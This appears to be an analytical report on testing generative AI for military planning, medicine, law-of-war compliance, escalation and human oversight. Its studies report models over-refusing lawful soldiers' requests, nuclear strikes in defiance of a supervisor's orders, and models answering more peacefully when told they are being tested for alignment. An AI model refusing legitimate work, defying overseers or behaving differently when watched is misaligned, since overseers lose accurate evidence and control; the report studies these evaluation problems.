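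The human planners had a harder job than usual. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that his team had deliberately taken them outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems spanning air, sea, space and cyberspace, using about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents. One airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had reworked every spreadsheet and narrative in the briefing package so that its software could process them.

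The comparison is also between the best tool and typical people. If six equally good tools each produced a workable plan 85% of the time, and evaluators judged 30 plans from each, the highest-scoring tool would on average score about 93% through luck alone. The Air Force has not published how many plans the 97% is based on, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is luck.

Claude's example involved weather, but in the third round weather came up only when staff announced events such as a closed airfield. The result therefore doesn't show whether the tools would now avoid choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but the tools were working from a short set of documents that people had checked.

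The tools were probably still better at absorbing unfamiliar data within an hour. People in a real headquarters are also tired and rushed, and they forget figures that a computer retains. But Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

The evidence on usefulness is thinner. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. That is one user's impression, and the Air Force has not published how long it took to finish such a plan. The public accounts also omit how often operators accepted a faulty plan, which matters most if a crew has to choose among hundreds of options.

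The Air Force did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which language models their tools used. The models date from 2025, and the comparison needs repeating with current models, crews trained for the task and the same prepared data for every tool. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round that had some of the means to do this. Government-owned software let competing companies' tools run in one system, and researchers measured runs with and without the tools in real time. The published account contains no figures for speed or workable plans.

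### What current models leave out

A more recent study, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models on mission analysis, an early step of American joint planning. In this step, before anyone proposes a plan, the staff works out what its orders require, what limits apply, which facts are reliable and what the commander still needs to know. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Most of the researchers work for the AI vendor Scale AI.

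Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. Each model read a packet and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words, which another language model marked against pass-or-fail requirements. The experts had written 1,257 of these requirements across the ten crises. A brief earned 9, 5 or 2 points for each requirement it met, depending on the requirement's importance, and lost 5 or 9 points for specific errors, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

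A small version of the test might have ten requirements worth 9 points each and ten worth 5, for a maximum of 140. A brief that meets six of the first group and four of the second earns 74 points. If it also makes one error with a 9-point penalty, its score drops to 65 out of 140, or 0.46. On the real test, the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.57 and got 62% of the individual items right.

The models did best where they could copy an answer from the packet. They met 58% of the requirements that a single document answered, 49% of those that involved combining several facts, and 33% of those that called for a judgement no document contained. They identified limits on the operation fairly well, at 72%, but met only 31% of the requirements about what the commander would need to know before deciding.

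About six in ten of the unmet requirements were plain omissions. In one scenario, the packet named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". The phrase is true, but an officer who has to request airfield access needs the names. The same brief listed the enemy regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of its killings in another, without explaining how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. An editor who checks such a brief sentence by sentence will find little to correct and can still miss what was left out.

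Every model also made outright mistakes, averaging three to five of the listed wrong moves per brief, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest but ranked only fifth in meeting requirements. A headquarters whose staff are better at filling gaps than at spotting false certainty might therefore prefer it to a model that meets more requirements.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed scores by at most 0.08 across five models, with no consistent direction. Removing the word limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078, so part of the shortfall reflects how much fits into a short brief.

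Nobody wrote human briefs for the test, so the 62% can't be compared with human performance. A planning team needs a week or more to write a brief and might score well below 100%. Four qualified planners who marked the same 190 items split two against two on 26 of them. A model's draft could easily be worth having even with its gaps. To find out, researchers would have to give the same packets to human teams, with and without a model, and measure the quality of the finished briefs.

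The gap between 97% in the Air Force's experiment and 62% here mainly reflects a difference in what was measured rather than a change in performance. Air Force evaluators judged whether a plan could work, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how much of a complete analysis was present. A workable plan can omit much of that analysis.

### Ranking models by civilian benchmarks

A commander choosing between models may want a simpler answer, such as a ranking. Michael Perry, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, tried to supply one in *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026). He finished the paper in 2025, and Air University Press published it in March 2026. He proposed judging a language model much as an officer judges a lieutenant, by character, competence and control.

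Character covers ethics, fairness and safety. Competence covers truthfulness, robustness and privacy, while control covers transparency and accountability. Perry gave each measure a weight between 0.8 and 1.5 according to its importance in war:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Internal knowledge; accuracy under misleading prompts | 1.5 |
| Avoiding hallucination; handling unfamiliar inputs; explicit ethical reasoning | 1.4 |
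| Transparency; accountability | 1.3 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety rules | 1.2 |
| Resisting sycophancy; not refusing harmless requests | 1.1 |
| Privacy | 0.8 |

Perry gave privacy the lowest weight because he expected secure networks to protect the data. His reasoning about priorities is clear, but he did not use the weights in a calculation because the underlying scores were on scales too different to combine. Instead, he compared the models' rankings by eye, giving more attention to the heavily weighted criteria. He judged OpenAI's and Meta's models best.

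Multiplying would not have been much better, because the number of tests on each subject would have mattered more than Perry's priorities. The table has six privacy tests weighted 0.8 each, for a total of 4.8, but only one test of misleading prompts, weighted 1.5. Rankings also don't show how far apart the models are, since the first and eighth may differ by one percentage point or thirty.

All the rankings came from TrustLLM, a civilian benchmark from 2024, and covered models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They don't show which model to buy in late 2026. TrustLLM did not measure control, so a third of the framework had no scores. Perry proposed two new scores to fill this gap, one for how well a model explains its output and one for how well its advice can be traced to its inputs, but nobody had developed them yet.

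Newer models would not fix the mismatch between civilian tests and military work. A civilian safety test may reward a model for refusing a question about explosives that a bomb-disposal team needs answered. Perry cited Llama 2's refusals of harmless prompts, and the problem has persisted since. In the mission analysis test, a content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one crisis and four of five for another.

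A test with military questions is not necessarily closer to staff work either. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, noted that existing defence benchmarks mostly test fixed knowledge or reasoning about scenarios. They built a new benchmark of 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice questions from American doctrine and ten years of defence news. One language model wrote the questions from these sources and another filtered out the weak ones. A good score would indicate that a model understands military terms and recent events, which is useful to know before asking it to plan, but would not show whether the model notices when two intelligence reports it has been given disagree.

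### Chatbots for military medicine

In late 2024, the Defense Department's central AI office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence tested language models for military medicine through red-teaming, in which participants deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts used fictional cases to probe three popular models, whose names the organisers concealed. The two tasks were summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser.

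The participants reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A department spokesperson told DefenseScoop, in *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025), that these included demographic bias, but disclosed little else. The error rate depends on how many replies the participants tested. If 200 people had each tried 20 prompts on all three models, 800 faults would amount to about 7% of the replies. With five prompts each, it would be about 27%. Even a known rate would not describe ordinary use, because the participants were deliberately looking for faults.

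A civilian exercise with 80 participants was more informative because its organisers counted the prompts. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, reviewers judged 25.8% of GPT-3.5's replies inappropriate, compared with 16% of GPT-4's and 20.4% of those from GPT-4o, a later model. Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, 21.5% received inappropriate replies from the updated models. All these models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current ones, but the replies that got worse illustrate why evaluators need to repeat tests after each update.

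The military exercise was supposed to make such repetition easy. According to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, the department planned to turn its findings into datasets for evaluating future tools. Matthew Johnson, who led the programme, said the medical use of generative AI was still in the "earlier stages of piloting and experimentation".

Wider use followed within two years. From 31 October to 11 December 2025, the Defense Health Agency tried a tool that records conversations between patients and clinicians and drafts the clinical notes. The agency then introduced it in military hospitals and clinics worldwide, citing the pilot's success (*Ambient listening to support warfighters*, 2026). It is unclear whether the promised datasets played any part in that decision. The 2024 findings don't settle whether this tool is reliable, because it does a somewhat different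 job. But testers could sensibly start with the cases that exposed demographic bias, for instance by changing only a patient's sex or ethnicity and comparing the notes.

### Reports to Congress in five hours

Pentagon officials claimed in June 2026 that using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress had cut the work from 200 hours to five, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). No accuracy check of the reports appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the five hours include review.

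The value of the claim depends on whether the five hours included checking. Suppose a report contains 150 factual statements, such as costs, dates and delivery schedules. Spending two minutes checking each against its source would take five hours, leaving no time for drafting or for considering what is missing. If officials spent five hours on the draft and another 40 on checks, the saving would still be large and the report might well be sound. If the five hours covered everything, they probably skipped most of the checking.

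Some of the original 200 hours may also have gone on work that is not visible in the finished text, such as telephoning a programme office to ask why two cost figures differ. A model given both figures can use one and write a smooth paragraph around it. Members of Congress would struggle to notice, because they request these reports to learn things only the department knows.

The department could test the claim with an inexpensive trial. It could take twenty old reports whose facts it has already verified, have staff produce them again with GenAI.mil, and ask reviewers to count errors and omissions in both versions without knowing which is which. It should record drafting hours and checking hours separately.

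### A test that a unit can run

Small units cannot assemble a panel of specialists for every tool. In *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* (2025), Daniel Levinson, a software entrepreneur who became a Space Force lieutenant colonel, proposes that each team appoint one subject expert as its "quality assurance sentinel". This person would assemble 20 to 50 test cases for each use of the model and run them periodically and after every change to the model or the prompt. A spreadsheet is enough to record the inputs, outputs and scores.

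A squadron might want a model to write a daily half-page summary of which satellites have changed orbit. The sentinel picks 40 past days for which analysts already know what happened. Some should be days without manoeuvres, to test whether the model invents one, and some should include conflicting reports. To measure correctness, the sentinel compares each day's summary with the known answer and counts false statements and missed manoeuvres.

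Levinson's scheme concentrates on output quality, but two more columns would show whether the tool saves time and whether reviewers catch its errors. In the first, the sentinel records how many minutes an analyst needs to make the summary fit to send. If editing takes 15 minutes and writing from scratch takes 40, the tool is useful. For the second, a colleague who has not seen the answers reviews the summaries under normal time pressure, and the sentinel counts the errors that remain.

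Suppose the supplier then updates the model. The old version produced acceptable summaries for 36 of the 40 days, and the new one does so for 33. The summaries for six days went from acceptable to unacceptable, and those for three days improved from unacceptable to acceptable. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven among nine changes would occur about half the time, so the lower total is weak evidence that the new version is worse. The sentinel should still read the six new failures. If all six are for days on which one satellite moved twice, the squadron has found a specific weakness. It can then return to the old version, if that is still available, or have analysts write the summaries for such days.

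A set this small cannot support strong claims. If all 40 summaries are acceptable, that shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 7% of summaries overall are unacceptable. With 20 cases the limit is 14%, and with 50 it is 6%. Such a limit may be enough for a summary that an analyst edits anyway, but it is far too weak for a warning that triggers an automatic response. The test is mainly useful for catching large changes quickly. If an update makes one summary in ten unacceptable, 40 representative cases have about a 99% chance of including at least one failure.

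Levinson also wants the sentinel to approve every output used in a briefing. That is a heavy burden for one person and makes the unit depend on that person's attention. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, recommended a benchmark repository for the Defense Department, which could spare units with similar jobs from each writing their own cases. The squadron would still have to keep adding recent days of its own, or its analysts would end up fitting their prompts to the same 40.

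## Do generative models respect the law of war and avoid escalation?

A complete, workable plan can still be unlawful. If a model drafts an otherwise sound plan for taking a town but opens it with an artillery strike on a working hospital, the officer who orders the strike may commit a war crime. The law of war binds people, not software, so researchers measure how often a model proposes something that a person could not lawfully order.

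### Distinction and proportionality

Most of these tests are based on two rules, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions put into treaty form in 1977. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts both rules.

Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A bridge that carries ammunition lorries qualifies, even if farmers also use it. The law classes every object as either a military objective or a civilian object, although officers often call such a bridge "dual-use".

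Proportionality applies to targets that have passed the first test. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Destroying the bridge on market day may break this rule even if destroying it at three in the morning might not. A related duty, precaution, requires the attacker to look for a time when fewer civilians would be at risk.

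Testers can check a model's compliance with the principle of distinction against a list of targets. Proportionality is harder to test because it requires weighing lives against military advantage, which have no common unit, and the treaty sets no numerical threshold.

### Questions about the rules

The simplest test is whether a model knows the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 519 multiple-choice questions based on three American sources: the Defense Department's manual on the law of war, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire), and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers matters such as officers' financial disclosures. Language models from three companies each received the exact text of a clause and wrote a question with three possible answers. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and checked by hand that the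 clause supported only the answer marked as correct.

A question of this type might describe an enemy rocket battery that fires from a quarry 80 metres from a farmhouse where five people live, and ask which rule governs an attack on it:

- A. The attack is forbidden, because civilians might die.
- B. The attack may go ahead if the expected harm to the family is not excessive in relation to the anticipated advantage, and if the unit takes feasible precautions.
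- C. The attack may go ahead without further limits, because the battery is a military objective.

The correct answer is B. Answer A is wrong because civilian deaths do not always make an attack unlawful, and C is wrong because it applies distinction but leaves out proportionality. A staff officer would still have to decide whether five deaths would be excessive. That depends on whether the battery is about to shell a town or has run out of rockets, and on whether the family will leave the house in the morning. Answer B only repeats the rule, so a model can choose it and still judge the attack badly.

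Johns and colleagues tested 21 models on 519 questions. Most of the models were small or old, partly because forces near the front need models that run on modest hardware. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 answered the most questions correctly (95.4%), and Mistral 7B the fewest (81.1%). Guessing would yield 33%. If a model guesses only when it can't otherwise answer, the best models could answer about 93% of the questions without guessing and the worst about 72%. The models scored lowest on moral reasoning in operations and the treatment of detainees, where the questions depend on intent and duty. They rarely refused to answer. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on nine questions.

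### Choosing targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how models act when nobody mentions the law of war. In each simulation, one model played six invented nations through 14 turns of an air conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a power station, and five on civilian targets such as a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten per region.

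| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (six nations, 14 turns, three actions each). A program that picked at random would have ordered about 42 strikes on civilian targets, so even Llama avoided such targets most of the time. But the principle of distinction forbids every attack directed at civilians, so even one proposal to bomb a refugee camp in a long campaign is a proposal to commit a crime.

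The difference between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes ordered is too large to attribute to chance, while GPT-4o's number does not differ reliably from either. Region had no measurable effect on civilian strikes, but Gemini and Llama ordered dual-use strikes more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

Drinkall measured harm by giving each dual-use and civilian target a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The idea comes from American practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with 30 expected civilian deaths reportedly needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president. Llama's strikes averaged 28.4 expected civilian deaths and Gemini's averaged 17.6. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four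 turns to 27.7 in the last five.

A few strikes on protected places can raise such averages sharply. Nine attacks on bridges and one on a hospital average 25.5, although each bridge attack counts as only 5. The values also leave out military advantage, so they cannot show whether any strike was disproportionate. An attack on a port with 19 expected deaths may be lawful if the port is unloading missiles, while an attack on a bridge with 5 may be unlawful if soldiers never use the bridge.

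Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing proportionality with *WARBENCH*. They based 136 scenarios on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. Three specialists in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which a panel of three language models used to mark the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92% of the points where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for a laptop, at 31%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. Models that failed to notice a legal limit also tended to break it, which suggests that most violations began with this failure.

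Two of the three graders were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, so each helped grade its own answers. That could affect the ranking of the top models but hardly explains a gap of 61 points. Errors also add up over a plan, as they do over an agent's steps. If five legal limits apply, a model with an independent 92% chance of respecting each will break at least one in about a third of its plans.

The low scores matter most for units that lose contact with a data centre and must rely on a model running on their own equipment. Engineers often compress such models by storing their internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B from 16 bits per number to 4, its legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%, so a test of the uncompressed model doesn't show how the compressed one will behave.

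### Refusing lawful requests and obeying unlawful ones

A model may also refuse a lawful request, as when a patrol leader who wants soldiers to recognise roadside bombs asks how insurgents disguise them. Or it may comply with an unlawful request, such as one to plan a strike on a refugee column.

These errors violate different requirements. A model that refuses the patrol leader is unreliable because it does not perform its stated use. The 2020 principles and NSPM-11 both require reliability. Planning the strike on refugees may be a reliable response to an instruction, but it violates the requirement of lawfulness and removes one obstacle to carrying out a bad order. The vendor's contract is a separate matter, since a model can refuse a request that the contract allows.

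FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured the first error. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic requests that they thought a model might consider unsafe. Among 31 public models, outright refusals ranged from 26% for DeepSeek R1 to 98% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. GPT-5.2 refused 95%, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so benefits if general ones look unusable. They also selected requests likely to provoke refusal, so the figures don't represent ordinary use. Still, some models refuse many requests that soldiers legitimately need answered. ARMOR could not have revealed this, because its makers screened out violent wording.

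To test for the second error, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 requests that would violate the law of war. Most models refused more than 90%, and the best refused over 98%, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which calls these refusals encouraging but fragile. The requests were openly unlawful, such as asking for advice on targeting civilians. An officer who asks how to silence a mortar in an apartment block is making a lawful request, but the model may propose levelling the block, and neither refusal test would detect that.

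A model can easily make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. One that refuses everything would score 100% on the unlawful requests but be useless to the veterans. Evaluators therefore need both error rates for the same model, preferably from pairs of requests that differ in one legally decisive fact. For example, ammunition lorries cross the bridge in one request, and only refugees cross it in the other. A model that refuses both is reacting to the subject rather than applying the law.

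In tests by Li and colleagues, the commercial models refused every scenario drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence and legal dilemmas were similar. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied with the law slightly less often when it did answer, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of legal judgement.

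A needless refusal is also easier to notice than an unlawful proposal, which may look like any other line in a plan. After a refusal, a staff with time to spare can do the work by hand. For a targeting aid, an authority might reasonably accept several needless refusals to avoid one unlawful proposal, but that trade-off would change for a system that helps a ship's crew defend against an incoming missile.

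### Simulated crises

The law of war governs how forces fight, which is a separate matter from whether to start or escalate a war. A model could therefore recommend a disastrous escalation in which every target was lawful.

Research on this risk grew rapidly after *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models act as the leaders of eight invented nations in scenarios that included an invasion and a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models they tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. The 2026 paper also describes work by Xu and colleagues (2025), who found similar behaviour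 in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders.

In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues had models and national security experts play the same war game between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Shrivastava and colleagues found, also in 2024, that rewording a crisis prompt or running it again changed the decision. This inconsistency is a problem for testing, and it also means that the advice a commander receives depends partly on luck.

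Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games between models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of a game against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) on 86% of its sides, Gemini on 79% and GPT-5.2 on 64%.

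All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only one of those was a model's choice, made by Gemini. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. The rule adds realism, because real nuclear crises have included many near-misses, but attributing those two wars to GPT-5.2's decisions would overstate how far it chose to escalate.

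Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons when playing one of the six sides it played without a deadline, and all eight it played with a deadline. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The design may have contributed, because every game produced a winner and conceding moved a player closer to losing.

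In August 2026, researchers from CSIS and Scale AI published a test with far more data, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied which country the model was deciding for, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could avoid force, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them. The share of answers choosing either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

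The models' answers varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and chose to avoid escalation most often (58%), but it also chose nuclear use most often (1.9%).

Changing the country in an otherwise identical scenario had a larger effect than adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when North Korea was the acting state and 10% when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The difference might be desirable for an analyst who uses a model to play the enemy, provided it reflects the country's doctrine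 and not its reputation.

The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against a rival that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each of three situations 30 times in each of four languages. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In an evenly balanced game, it did so in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 and four other models recommended a launch in most runs, whatever the language.

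In another experiment, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the situation where it was winning and told it to write its analysis in English. The prompt was already in English, but launches rose from 40% to 93% with this instruction. When the English prompt asked for the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

GPT-5.2's results also cast doubt on refusals as a safeguard. The model refused 95% of the veterans' requests but recommended a needless nuclear launch in every English run of Touchent's game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refuse when asked directly about nuclear use.

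*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) examined how telling models they are being tested affects their answers. Twenty recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios combined high or low values of five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the ratings with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. With the added sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model.

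Chupilkin's design also shows why the fall occurred. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but when the sentence was added, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. The change came mostly from models giving less weight to success and public support, with no clear general increase in the weight of civilian deaths. A safety test that announces its purpose could therefore record more peaceful answers and different priorities than a planning staff would get.

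### From a simulation to a headquarters

None of these studies tested a system that armed forces actually use, so their findings may not apply to one. Critics can object that the choices were artificial. Half the actions on Drinkall's menu were strikes, which he acknowledges may have encouraged striking. Touchent removed every practical reason not to launch. Jensen and colleagues checked the effect of their own menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the rest, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. For 28 of the 40 alternatives the models proposed, at least one of two experts judged that the closest listed option was the one the model had usually chosen before. Fixed menus therefore hide some nuance in a model's advice, but they did not cause most of the tendencies found in that study.

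The models' sensitivity to prompts is a more serious objection to the numbers. If one instruction can move a launch rate from 40% to 93%, neither figure describes the model in general, and neither can be applied to GenAI.mil. But staff at a headquarters also have to choose how to word their questions, and they will not test many wordings to see whether the advice holds. This sensitivity is therefore the finding most likely to carry over from the laboratory to military use, even though the rates do not.

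This sensitivity could be useful. A single added sentence made all of Chupilkin's models less willing to start a war, and a ministry could put a similar sentence into the standing instructions of its planning tools. It would then need to check what else had changed, because a planner that pays less attention to the chance of success is not obviously better. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to an average of 0.06 and so hardly distinguished between the 32 situations any more.

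The evidence from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o is dated, but some of the same patterns have recurred in newer models. Inconsistent answers and large framing effects appeared in 2024 and again in the models of 2026, across long games, multiple-choice questions and numerical ratings.

The reply is weaker for escalation itself, because the studies' agreement may partly reflect a shared design. Drinkall adapted the code of Rivera and colleagues, and nearly all the studies cast the model as a leader or adviser in a crisis, with force among the options. Results differed when the design did. In Chupilkin's test, the average willingness to start a war was low even without the added sentence. Of these researchers, only Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis to human experts, so there is also little to compare the models with. Experts might also have threatened nuclear war with a deadline approaching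 and no penalty for losing a city.

The last objection is that nobody reviewed the model's choices in these simulations, whereas commanders decide what to do with the options from Agent Network. The rate of civilian strikes in a simulation is therefore not a rate of unlawful attacks, and most officers would surely reject a proposal to bomb a refugee camp. They may find it harder to reject a list of three plausible strikes that omits the option to wait a day. To learn how often officers accept such lists, researchers would have to include officers in the simulations and compare their decisions with and without the model's advice.

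## Can people oversee what generative models produce?

Defence officials usually answer doubts about a model's advice by saying that a person decides whether to act on it. In the second week of the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. His promise makes clear who is responsible for a strike, but human oversight also depends on whether that person can tell a sound recommendation from a faulty one.

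### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a language model in a headquarters summarises 40 intelligence reports about a warehouse, and an officer has to decide whether to propose the warehouse as a target. According to the summary, several sources have seen ammunition there. To catch a mistake, the officer needs information that did not come from the model, such as the original reports or a fresh photograph. The officer also needs time to study it and enough competence to notice, for instance, that three of the sources are repeating one another. The officer must also have the authority to refuse without first proving the model wrong.

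Research on oversight in general has produced a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that people oversee a system effectively only if they know enough about the situation (epistemic access), can change the outcome (causal power), control their own actions (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). How much knowledge or power is enough depends on the task. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes how a threat from another person can take away an overseer's self-control and how poor working conditions can reduce motivation and attention.

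A formal approval does not establish any of this. The log contains the same name and time whether the officer read all 40 reports or only the summary, so an inspector with only the log could not tell whether the officer had exercised the "appropriate" judgement that Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons.

### What an approval rate conceals

Suppose a model produces 1,000 such summaries and 5% contain a serious error. A reviewer with time to open the sources catches 80% of the errors, while one working under time pressure catches 30%.

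| | Reviewer with time | Reviewer under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries received | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty summaries caught | 40 | 15 |
| Faulty summaries approved | 10 | 35 |
| Approval rate, if no sound summary is rejected | 96% | 98.5% |

The second, hurried reviewer lets through three and a half times as many errors as the first, but their approval rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points. If the hurried reviewer also rejects 25 sound summaries by mistake, both reviewers approve exactly 960. A supervisor who sees a 96% approval rate therefore cannot tell which reviewer produced it unless somebody knows which summaries were wrong.

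### Experiments with military decisions

People can fail as reviewers in two opposite ways. Automation bias leads them to accept a machine's output without enough checking, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The established practice in the units involved was to favour the automatic settings. By contrast, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system before shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

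*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

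People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the middle group's higher rate as a "beginner's" overconfidence. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often correct. Participants had also identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, so many had good reason to want help.

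Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including those where the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

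This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it doesn't show that their training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, took part three years after the public did, and scored 77% in practice against the public's 52%. They also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which would be sensible in a headquarters. In the experiment, though, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so a misleading briefing about a system's testing could have influenced them too.

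The same study reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their aversion to the advice. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases where a participant's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

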